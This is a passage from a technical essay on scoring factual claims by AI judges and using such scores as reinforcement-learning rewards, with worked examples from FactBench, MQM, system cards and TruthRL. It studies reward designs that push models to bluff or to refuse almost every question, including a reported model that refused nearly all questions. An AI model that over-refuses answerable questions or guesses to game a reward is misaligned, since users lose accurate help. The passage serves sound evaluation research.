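| Half of the true and half of the false claims | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 60% of the true claims, 10% of the false ones | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 20% of the true and 20% of the false claims | 0.50 | never worth making | never worth making |

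The third row is plausible for obscure subjects. The web may have a page that confirms a real opening date, but it seldom has one that contradicts an invented anecdote. If unverifiable claims carry no penalty, a writer model gains by including claims that are probably false, because false claims usually go unpenalized. In the last row, searches find so little that with a penalty as small as 0.25, the writer should leave out even claims in which its confidence is 100%. A single value of u can therefore be too low for one subject and too high for another. This distorts the totals when a system only measures finished answers, and in reinforcement learning it would also shape what the model writes.

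### Where published weights come from

Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, give one of the few published reasons for a particular value of u. Their system labels claims in answers to real users' questions as supported, unsupported or undecidable, based on web searches. It then calculates a hallucination score:

H = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(number of verifiable claims).

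"Verifiable" here describes the kind of statement, not the verdict, so the number under the root includes undecidable claims. Answer A would score 2/√10 = 0.63 and answer B 2.5/√10 = 0.79, so A is better because its penalty is lower.

Two annotators checked 570 undecidable claims from 100 answers by four models to choose the weight of 0.5, and found that 57% were factual and 43% were not. If an undecidable claim is false about half the time, counting it as half an error makes the numerator an estimate of the number of false claims. This argument is reasonable, but the measured rate gives a weight of 0.43, and the weight differs by model. For GPT-4o, 32% of undecidable claims were not factual, compared with 49% for Llama 3.1 405B. If A and B came from GPT-4o, B's penalty would be 5 × 0.32 = 1.6 and B would win, but if they came from Llama, it would be 5 × 0.49 = 2.45 and A would win.

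Even the 43% may overstate the share of false claims. In the paper's main annotation exercise, annotators chose between "factual" and a second label that covered both refuted claims and claims they couldn't settle. If annotators used the same labels for the 570 claims, some of the 43% could be true.

The square root is harder to justify. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues wanted to keep many correct claims from masking the errors in a long answer. The square root grows more slowly than the number of claims, but so do many other functions. With the square root, an answer four times as long with the same proportion of errors scores twice as badly. Two refuted claims in a ten-claim answer give a score of 0.63, while eight in a forty-claim answer give 1.26.

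The choice of formula affected at least one close ranking. On questions of moderate difficulty, Llama 3.1 70B had slightly higher factual precision than the 405B version (75.8% against 75.1%), but the larger model had a slightly better, meaning lower, hallucination score (0.70 against 0.71). The larger model's answers contained fewer unsupported claims but more undecidable ones, partly because it used more words such as "solid" and "well-known", which no source could confirm or refute. Precision counts both kinds of claim as full errors, while the hallucination score halves the penalty for undecidable ones. The two formulas also treat length differently, which may also have contributed. The 0.01 gap in hallucination score is too small to show that either model is better.

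Translation researchers have a longer tradition of weighting errors. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error in a passage and give it a type and a severity. A major error may mislead the reader, or is in an important part of the text. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning. Their weights were:

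| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

The MQM standard had recommended weights of 1 for a minor error, 10 for a major one and 100 for a critical one. Freitag and colleagues fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and repeatedly resampled the data to see how much the ranking of translation systems changed. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. That is a good reason to use 5 for ranking translation systems, but the result comes from a particular set of systems and isn't evidence that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one.

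Freitag and colleagues gave more practical reasons for the other weights. Minor punctuation errors count for little because software can easily correct them and professional translators tend to regard them as insignificant. The translators marked at most five errors in a passage, so the 25 points for a garbled passage equal the worst score otherwise possible. This limit also means that a passage with nine major errors gets the same penalty as one with five. Freitag and colleagues dropped the "critical" level because its meaning depends on the application, and they expected translators to disagree about where it begins.

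Their English-to-German results include a pair of systems whose order depends on the weights. The figures are average penalty points per passage:

| System | From major errors | From minor errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| eTranslation | 1.18 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 1.15 | 1.22 | 2.35 |

The parts don't quite add up to the totals because of rounding. eTranslation wins, but it lost more points to major errors than Tencent did. Roughly doubling all major weights would make the systems tie, which means a weight of about 10 for an ordinary major error, the same as in the MQM standard. The differences are so small that rounding alone could put the tying weight anywhere from about 6 to 18, so the safest conclusion is that these errors don't show which system is better.

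Later studies adopted the weights without repeating the search. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) followed the earlier study's recommendation when nine professional translators graded its output, and *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) lists the same weights in work on language models as translation judges. Common weights make results easier to compare. But the search for a stable ranking used translation systems from 2020, so it can't show that 5 is still the best choice for newer systems, let alone for factual claims.

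AI developers also distinguish major from minor errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and performance document for that model, is the source of a chart called *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. It reports three separate measures:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
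| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The chart doesn't combine major and minor errors into a total, so there is no need to decide how many minor errors equal a major one. gpt-5-thinking is best on both error measures, so it ranks first whatever weight readers give to each. o3 is slightly better than GPT-4o on incorrect claims but worse on answers with a major error.

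The length of o3's answers alone could account for this reversal, even if its errors are no more serious. Longer answers have more chances to contain an error. If every claim is either correct or incorrect and the percentages pool all claims, o3 makes about 1.12 incorrect claims per answer and GPT-4o about 1.01. o3's figure is 11% higher, but its share of answers with a major error is only 7% higher.

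The measure of major errors also implicitly weights errors, because it ignores minor errors and every major error after the first. An answer with one major error scores the same as an answer with six. This makes sense if one major error is enough to make an answer unusable, but it means that reducing six major errors to two doesn't improve the score.

OpenAI later reported the same two error measures for newer models. According to Aigazine, a news site, the document for GPT-5.2 gives 0.8% incorrect claims and 5.8% of answers with a major error, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. The GPT-5 Thinking figures differ greatly from the 4.5% and 4.8% in the earlier chart, with the first much lower and the second higher. A change in the prompts, the grader or the definition of "major" could explain this, so the two sets of results shouldn't go in one table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System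 Card* (2026) similarly warns that its safety test scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier documents because the graders and datasets have changed.

### Evidence and harm

A penalty based only on verdicts treats many different claims alike. In each row of this table, both claims cost r.

| Two refuted claims | Difference that the penalty ignores |
|---|---|
| An opening date wrong by two years, and one wrong by a century | Size of the error |
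| A claim the judge is almost sure is refuted, and one it could easily have called unverifiable | The judge's doubt |
| The wrong cause for a bridge's collapse, and the wrong colour for its railings | Importance to the answer |
| The wrong date for a bridge's anniversary party, and a load limit that is too high | Harm to someone who believes it |

The judge's uncertainty about a verdict can matter even to a reader who sees all three counts. If the judge had labeled one of answer A's two refuted claims unverifiable, A would have had the same counts as C and would have tied with B at u = 0.25 instead of u = 0.4. One uncertain verdict can therefore change the ranking of A and B for any u between those values.

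An unconfirmed claim can deserve a larger penalty than a refuted one if it could do much more harm. Suppose a parent asks about a children's medicine, and the answer gives a year of introduction that a source refutes and a dose that the search can't confirm. Expected harm is roughly the probability that a claim is false multiplied by the harm it would do if false. With invented figures, the year has a 95% chance of being wrong and a harm of 1, so its expected harm is 0.95. The dose has a 30% chance of being wrong and a harm of 100, so its expected harm is 30. The dose should therefore get the larger penalty, but it can't, because u can't exceed r.

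Calling the dose "refuted" would raise its penalty, but it would also give the false impression that a source contradicts it. A better solution is to keep the verdict and record harm separately, as MQM keeps the type of an error separate from its severity. A person or model can grade the possible harm from the claim alone, before the search, so that the evidence doesn't influence the grade. If hᵢ is the harm grade of claim i and wᵢ is 0, u or r depending on its verdict, the total becomes

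penalty = Σ hᵢwᵢ, summed over all claims.

The problem of choosing distances now applies to levels of harm as well as verdicts. The comparison that holds for all weights still works within each level. If, at every level, one answer has no more refuted claims than another and no more refuted and unverifiable claims combined, it is at least as good whatever numbers the developer assigns to the levels.

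Kalai and colleagues' objection that harm varies too much between users is strongest for a general benchmark. The developer of an assistant for pharmacists knows who will read the answers and which mistakes are dangerous. The developer may not want to rely on a weight for the worst mistakes, because under any finite penalty, enough improvements elsewhere can outweigh an unconfirmed dose. A rule that holds back every answer with an unconfirmed dose until a pharmacist has checked it prevents this.

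## What a verdict discards and how to keep it

A judge can answer "supported" on barely convincing evidence. If a program stores only the verdict, nobody can later tell that claim from one with strong evidence. Suppose a judge labels 100 claims as supported, and its calibrated probabilities of being true are 0.99 for 50 of them and 0.6 for the other 50. Counting the verdicts gives no errors, so the penalty is 0. Adding up the probabilities of error gives an expected 50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.4 = 20.5 false claims.

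A developer could get the same total without any probabilities by measuring how often this judge's "supported" verdicts are right. If 79.5% of such claims are true, 100 of them should contain 20.5 false ones. But the verdicts don't show which claims are more likely to be false, whereas the probabilities place about 20 of the 20.5 expected errors among the claims at 0.6. A person with time to check 20 claims would find about eight errors by picking them from that group, compared with about four by picking them at random from all 100.

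### Ties and ranking

AUROC measures how well scores rank true claims above false ones by comparing every true claim with every false one, counting ties as half. The 100 verdicts are identical, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5. With the probabilities, the true claim scores higher in 61% of pairs, lower in 1% and the same in 38%, so the AUROC is 0.80.

Verdicts that differ between claims do better, but they still leave many ties. If a judge accepts a share a of the true claims and rejects a share b of the false ones, the AUROC of its verdicts is

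ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2,

which is the judge's balanced accuracy. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.7 the result is again 0.80, and 34% of the pairs tie.

*Auditing the Judge* describes a sampled yes or no as a "one-bit degradation" of the probability behind it. Judges that assign "yes" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 can both answer "yes", though at 0.51 the answer is close to a coin toss. The paper therefore compares other methods with the judge's probability, because its verdict would be too easy to beat.

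### The cost of cutting a scale in two

Statisticians measured this kind of loss long before language models existed. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, considered two normally distributed variables and replaced one of them with "high" or "low". This multiplies their correlation by

e = h / √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of cases on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. For a cut at the mean, p is 0.5, h is 0.399 and e is 0.798. The variable then explains only 0.798², or 64%, as much of the variation in the other one. In one of Cohen's examples, a study with 80 cases had a 78% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. After the cut, the chance was 57%, the same as with 50 uncut cases.

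Splitting a variable in two loses more explanatory power when the cut is away from the middle. A cut one standard deviation from the mean puts 84% of cases on one side and keeps only 44% of the variable's explanatory power. Judges that label most claims as supported make a similarly uneven split.

More categories reduce the loss. Altman and Royston (2006) write in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. Under Cohen's assumptions, three equal groups keep 79% of the explanatory power and five keep 90%.

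These percentages are only a rough guide to verdicts. Judges' scores seldom follow a normal curve, and saturated scores may contain little information to lose. The three verdicts also don't all lie on a single scale. Cohen notes that a cut can raise the correlation if the data are extremely skewed or follow a step function, although he considers such cases uncommon in the behavioural sciences.

### Whether judges' probabilities contain anything useful

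The argument for continuous scores fails if a judge's probabilities are noise. One test is whether the mean of a judge's score distribution is more accurate than its single most likely score, since averaging in noise shouldn't help. The mean was more accurate in 42 of 48 comparisons in the revised version of *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), and in 92 of 120 in another version. It helped little when the judge reasoned before scoring, because reasoning concentrates the probabilities.

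*TrustJudge* tested whether a judge's scores agree with its own direct comparisons. They conflict, for example, when the judge scores one answer 4 and another 3 but picks the second when comparing the two. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, ordinary scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with the comparisons in 23.3% of pairs. Averaging the possible scores on that scale, weighted by their probabilities, cut this to 17.1%, and the full method, which also uses a finer scale, cut it to 14.9%. For GPT-4o, the full method reduced conflicts from 28.0% to 22.6%.

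Part of this gain comes from avoiding ties. The study also counts a conflict when two answers have equal scores but the judge prefers one of them, and continuous scores are rarely equal. Breaking ties with a coin toss would remove about half of these conflicts. It is more informative to compare the scores with reference scores that people had checked. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's score was the closer one in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge. The averages therefore made the judges more consistent, but hardly more accurate on that measure.

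The paper's results for direct comparisons are more convincing. The usual procedure is to show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if its verdicts differ, even if it was nearly certain in one order and undecided in the other. TrustJudge instead adds the probabilities from both orders. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of five-answer groups with contradictory preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. The share of comparisons that exactly matched the human-checked result rose from 80.4% to 81.6%, and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the smallest judge.

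Repeated runs contain similar information when a judge has to reason before giving a verdict. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* argues against reducing them to a majority vote, because a narrow split is weaker evidence than a strong consensus. A majority vote gives the same verdict for a claim with five "supported" votes out of nine as for one with all nine.

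### When the verdict is enough

None of this matters if a grade has only one use and the verdict already fits it. Suppose a program must keep or delete each claim, and it loses 1 point for deleting a true claim and r points for keeping a false one. It should keep a claim if the probability that it is true is above r/(1 + r), the same threshold as for deciding whether to make a claim. If the judge answers "supported" exactly when the probability is above that threshold, the program doesn't need the score, because 0.8 and 0.99 lead to the same action when both are above it.

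A verdict alone is not enough when users have different costs. The table gives the expected total cost for the 100 claims in the first example.

| Cost of a false claim left in | Threshold | Keep all 100 | Keep only the 50 at 0.99 | Delete all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | **20.5** | 30.5 | 79.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 61.5 | **31.5** | 79.5 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 4,100 | 130 | **79.5** |

The top row might describe someone writing a pub quiz, and the bottom row a pharmacist. The probabilities let each of them choose the option with the lowest loss, whereas 100 identical verdicts only let them keep every claim or delete every claim, which doubles the loss in the middle row.

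The probabilities have this advantage only if they are calibrated. If claims scored 0.99 are true only 90% of the time, the user in the bottom row is still right to delete them, but someone with a threshold of 0.95 would keep claims they should delete.

### Correcting a count of verdicts

Verdicts have an advantage of their own, which is that people can count a judge's errors and correct its totals. To do this for refuted claims, a developer treats supported and unverifiable as one group. People label a sample of claims, and the developer measures two rates:

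- sensitivity q₁, the share of refuted claims that the judge also calls refuted;
- specificity q₀, the share of other claims that the judge doesn't call refuted.

If θ is the true share of refuted claims, the judge will report a share p that combines correct detections and false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction as follows:

1. p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)
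2. p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)
3. θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of the refuted claims and 80% of the others, and labels 26% of a new set as refuted. The corrected share of refuted claims is (0.26 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.06/0.7, or about 8.6%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 86 are refuted, and the judge labels 77 of them as refuted. It also wrongly labels 183 of the other 914 as refuted, for a total of 260.

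The raw figure is three times too high because refuted claims are rare, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. About 30% of the flagged claims are flagged correctly. The correction formula fixes the total but can't identify which claims those are.

#### How many labels the correction needs

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected share as

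[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of claims the judge graded, and people labelled m₁ refuted claims and m₀ others. With 100 labels of each kind and a very large n, the 8.6% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The data would be compatible with no refuted claims at all.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, so labels for the other claims reduce it more. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Here, the best division of 200 labels is about 186 to 14, which reduces the margin to about 8 points.

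A margin of 2 points would take about 3,000 labels, even if they were divided in the best way. People could reach the same margin with about 750 labels by grading a random sample themselves, without the judge. With a better judge, one with 98% specificity, the correction would need only about 290 labels. A weak judge can also save labels if the developer reuses its error rates, because the 3,000 labels could serve any number of models, while the 750 would have to be collected again for each one.

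The denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when this number is small. The correction can also fail when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether titles recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For films, specificity was estimated from only three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

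#### Whether the error rates carry over

The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new claims as on the labelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, and the researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments, so the researchers describe using the same rates for such pairs as plausible but untested.

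The assumption can fail even if the judge doesn't change. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* notes that a correction developed on other data can be invalid if error rates vary from case to case. Suppose a judge clears 95% of unrefuted claims about famous bridges but only 75% of those about obscure ones. If a quarter of the labelled claims concern famous bridges, the overall specificity is 80%. The table shows what happens when the developer applies that figure to new claims, 8.6% of which are really refuted.

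| New claims | Share the judge calls refuted | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as the labelled ones | 26.0% | 8.6% |
| Only famous bridges | 12.3% | −11.0% |
| Only obscure bridges | 30.6% | 15.1% |

The negative result is obviously impossible, but 15.1% looks reasonable. The developer can guard against this by measuring separate rates for different subjects or by labelling a small sample of every new set.

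Lee and colleagues show that their estimate remains unbiased when the true share of refuted claims changes, as long as the error rates stay the same, while some alternatives become biased. Calibrated probabilities are more sensitive to this change. With the judge in the example, a "refuted" verdict is right 30% of the time when 8.6% of claims are refuted, but 82% of the time when half of them are, so a probability calibrated on one set would be badly wrong on the other.

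Developers can check and correct continuous scores as well as verdicts. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fitted a judge's scores to a small set of more expensive grades, then used a few such grades of each new system's responses to test whether the average error was still zero. On 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 supplying the expensive grades, confidence intervals from the raw scores never contained the true value in 50 runs. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The fit carried over to three other systems but failed on one designed to be unhelpful, and the test detected the failure. Because the expensive grades came from GPT-5, the experiment doesn't show that the corrected scores would match people's grades.

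#### All three verdicts at once

The correction also works without merging two of the verdicts. The developer measures how often the judge gives each verdict for each correct label, as in this invented example:

| Correct label | Judge: supported | Judge: unverifiable | Judge: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Unverifiable | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Refuted | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

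If the judge reports 63.5% supported, 24.3% unverifiable and 12.2% refuted, solving three equations for the three true shares gives 60%, 30% and 10%. This version needs six independent error rates instead of two, and enough labelled examples of every verdict to estimate them. It fails if two rows are nearly alike, for example because the judge gives unverifiable claims much the same verdicts as supported ones.

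### A probability for each verdict

A judge can also report a probability for each of the three verdicts, which distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence. A claim with no evidence might get 0.05 for supported, 0.9 for unverifiable and 0.05 for refuted, while a claim with conflicting sources might get 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45.

The ranked probability score, which weather forecasters use for ordered categories, measures how good such probabilities are. It adds up two squared errors:

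(P(refuted) − x)² + (P(refuted or unverifiable) − y)².

Here x is 1 if the correct verdict is refuted and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if it is refuted or unverifiable and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the correct verdict on "the Wexcombe Bridge opened in 1932" is supported, so x and y are both 0. One judge gives 0.6 to supported and 0.4 to unverifiable, and scores 0² + 0.4² = 0.16. Another gives 0.6 to supported and 0.4 to refuted, and scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. A logarithmic score would rate the two judges equally, because it depends only on the 0.6 each gave to the correct verdict. The ranked score penalizes misplaced probability more when it is further from the correct verdict.

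Each squared error is a Brier score for a yes-or-no question, so reporting honest probabilities still gives the best average result. But weighting the errors equally treats an unverifiable claim as exactly half as bad as a refuted one. A developer who sets a penalty of u for unverifiable claims and r for refuted ones can make the score consistent with those penalties by multiplying the first squared error by r − u and the second by u.

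A similar choice arises when a program turns the three probabilities back into one number. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2024) does this for judgements about whether a short text implies a statement, contradicts it or is neutral. It gives implied statements a value of 1, contradicted ones 0 and neutral ones 0.2, which is well below the midpoint but close to the average probability that people gave to neutral statements. The paper also reports that few statements had a high probability of being both implied and contradicted. That is less likely to hold for a packet of ten search results, which can easily contain sources that disagree.

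The main difficulty is getting meaningful probabilities. Token probabilities after written reasoning are often close to 0 or 1, and repeated runs multiply the computation needed. Training a judge to produce better probabilities requires several human labels for each claim. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* trains a judge to match the distribution of people's labels, but warns that a few labels give only a noisy estimate of that distribution.

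### Sending doubtful claims to a person

A program can keep the verdict for readers and use the confidence score to decide which claims a person should check. If there is time to review a fixed number of claims, the program sends those with the lowest confidence. Only the order matters, so the scores don't need calibration. *Auditing the Judge* gives a formula for the error rate among the claims that nobody reviews:

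π(1 − R) / (1 − b),

where π is the error rate before review, b the share of claims reviewed and R the share of errors that the review catches. In the first example, π is 0.205. Reviewing 20 of the claims scored 0.6 catches about 8 of the 20.5 errors, so R is 0.39 and the error rate among the other 80 claims is 15.6%. With 20 randomly chosen claims it would stay at 20.5%. Reviewing all 50 of the doubtful claims would reduce it to 1%.

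AUROC is an imperfect guide to choosing a score for this purpose, because it averages over every possible amount of review. For answers to mathematics problems, *Auditing the Judge* compared the judge's probability with a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For one model and dataset, the AUROCs didn't show a clear difference, but when only 5% of the answers could be reviewed, the classifier caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Across all six combinations of model and dataset, the gain at 5% review ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 points. The classifier needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals, and it ranked errors less well when applied to the other dataset.

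This design takes up the reviewer's time, and confident errors never reach the reviewer, including those that judges make when sources conflict. A team also can't use the reviewed claims to estimate the error rates needed to correct a total. In the example, 40% of the reviewed claims would be false, about twice the rate in the whole set. A team that also wants to correct its totals needs to add a random sample of the claims the judge was sure about. It should hide the judge's verdict from the people labelling that sample, because seeing the verdict pulls their answers towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its labelling form displayed the verdict.

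### Prediction intervals for ordered labels

Instead of a probability, a system can report a range of labels that should contain the correct one, say, 90% of the time. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, built such ranges with conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. People rate a set of items that the judge has also rated.
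2. A program records the absolute difference between the two ratings for each item and sorts the differences.
3. For 90% coverage with 99 items, it takes the 90th smallest difference, q.
4. For a new item that the judge rates ŷ, it reports the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

The coverage guarantee holds even when the judge is inaccurate, because the intervals widen to compensate. But the new items must be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means they come from the same source.

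Ordered labels need one more step because the ends of an interval can fall between ratings. For an interval from 2.2 to 3.9, Sheng and colleagues either shrink it to the only whole rating inside, 3, or expand it to run from 2 to 4. Shrinking removes no possible label, so coverage stays the same, while expanding can raise it but never lower it.

The intervals varied greatly in usefulness. When GPT-4o mini rated news summaries from 1 to 5, one of the more complex methods tested produced intervals for consistency with the article that averaged 0.69 points wide and contained 91% of the correct ratings. For coherence, the average width was 2.62 points. On four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 examples each, the same method's intervals contained only 84% to 86% of the correct ratings. Another method exceeded 95% coverage, but its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide on a scale that spans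 4, so they ruled out very few ratings.

With three verdicts, a range could be "supported or unverifiable", which gives a reader more information than either label alone. But a range can't contain supported and refuted without unverifiable, so a claim with strong evidence on both sides gets all three labels. The guarantee is also an average over all claims, so if 3% of them are refuted, the ranges could miss every refuted claim and still contain the correct verdict 97% of the time. Separate guarantees for each verdict would prevent this, but they require enough labelled examples of refuted claims, which are the hardest to collect. The method also needs the judge's token probabilities, and Sheng and colleagues used half of each dataset for calibration.

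## Verdicts and scores as training rewards

In training, a grade matters only relative to the grades of other answers. Most recent factuality research makes this comparison with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rescales the grades. This rescaling can cancel a carefully chosen penalty or give a tiny difference between two scores a large effect.

### How GRPO uses a grade

For each question, the model being trained writes a group of answers, often four or eight, and a program gives each answer a reward. The advantage of answer i is

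Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. It also applies a KL penalty, weighted by a number β, to limit how far the model drifts from its starting point.

Every word of an answer gets the same advantage. If a biography with 30 claims gets a low reward because of one wrong date, the update also makes the 29 correct claims less likely. Training singles out the wrong date only over many groups, as the correct claims also appear in answers with high rewards.

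Two common changes to a reward have no effect on the advantages:

1. Adding c to every reward also adds c to the mean, so rᵢ − mean stays the same.
2. Multiplying every reward by a positive number k multiplies both rᵢ − mean and the standard deviation by k, so their ratio stays the same.

These are the conversions that Stevens allowed for interval scales. So if the reward is the negative of the penalty uU + rR, GRPO's updates depend only on the ratio of u to r, just as a ranking of finished answers does.

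### When the size of a penalty cancels

When the answers in a group get only two different rewards, even the size of the gap between those rewards has no effect on the advantages. If a share q of the answers gets the higher reward, their advantage is √((1 − q)/q), and the advantage of the others is −√(q/(1 − q)). For example, if four answers get rewards of 0, −1, −1 and −1, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are 1.73 for the best answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If the penalty is ten times larger, the rewards are 0, −10, −10 and −10, the mean is −7.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so the advantages are the same.

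The same arithmetic magnifies small differences between scores. If a judge rates four answers 8, 8, 8 and 9 out of 10, the last answer gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the ratings were 0, 0, 0 and 10. The extra point may reflect only a style that the judge tends to score higher. If the judge had given all four answers the same verdict, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

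Dr. GRPO, a variant that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used for their factuality reward, does not divide by the standard deviation. The two sets of rewards then give advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 in the first case and 7.5 and −2.5 in the second. A larger penalty therefore produces larger advantages, and a one-point difference between ratings produces only small ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also change when a model should answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −r, with r = 3. Answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance p of being right is above r/(1 + r) = 0.75. But in a group with one attempt and one refusal, the division gives the attempt an advantage of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Its average advantage is 2p − 1, which is positive for any p above 0.5, however large the penalty. With seven attempts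 and one refusal, the break-even point is about 0.67, and only in much larger groups does it approach 0.75. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when training teaches a model to bluff, leaves out the division and notes that it moves the threshold.

With three outcomes in a group, only the position of the middle one matters. Setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, this position is

m = (middle − worst) / (best − worst).

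If the middle outcome is a refusal, m is also the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than refusing, ignoring the distortion from small groups. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a two-way reward that treats refusals as errors with a three-way reward that places them halfway between errors and right answers. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, places refusals above the halfway point. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary reward that gives a refusal the same reward as a right answer.

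| Reward | Right | Refusal | Wrong | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL's two-way reward | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| TruthRL's three-way reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| KnowRL's reward for correctness | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |
| Binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reward in the first row encourages guessing, as do the benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". With the reward in the last row, a model that is 99% sure of its answer would still get a higher average reward by refusing, so something other than the reward has to keep it answering.

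### Separating refusals from errors

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained models on short questions from a benchmark called CRAG. A language model compared each answer with a reference answer. When a group of answers contains only refusals and wrong answers, the two-way reward gives all of them −1, so the model being trained learns nothing from that group. The three-way reward scores the refusals higher than the wrong answers. When a group contains only refusals and right answers, both rewards score the right answers higher.

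The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieved documents in the prompt, averaged over CRAG and three other benchmarks.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-way reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated refusals. Compared with it, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and the error rate by 28.9 points. The three-way reward therefore gives the better model if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.27 times the credit for a correct one. On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward refused 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward was wrong nearly every time.

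Wei, Yang and colleagues also moved the middle outcome, with these results on CRAG:

| Reward for refusing | m | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Behaviour changed in the direction that m predicts. Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for a refusal, because it gives the highest value of right answers minus wrong ones. But that measure has the same weights as the reward, so the result is unsurprising. The model in the last row is better for anyone who considers a wrong answer more than 1.7 times as bad as a right one is good.

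The quality of the judge mattered at least as much as the value of m. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule-based check, the trained model refused to answer almost every question. It was wrong on 3.6% of the questions and right on almost none. The rules probably rejected many right answers that were worded differently from the reference, so attempts would have scored lower than they should have.

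A writer model refuses instead of making a claim, whereas "unverifiable" is a verdict on a claim it has already made. Suppose a developer copies TruthRL's numbers and gives each supported claim 1, each unverifiable claim 0 and each refuted claim −1. The model then earns the same reward for stating that the Wexcombe Bridge was popular with painters, which no source mentions, as for leaving it out. Like any penalty in which u is 0, this gives the model no incentive to leave out unverifiable claims.

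### A reward for having no contradictions

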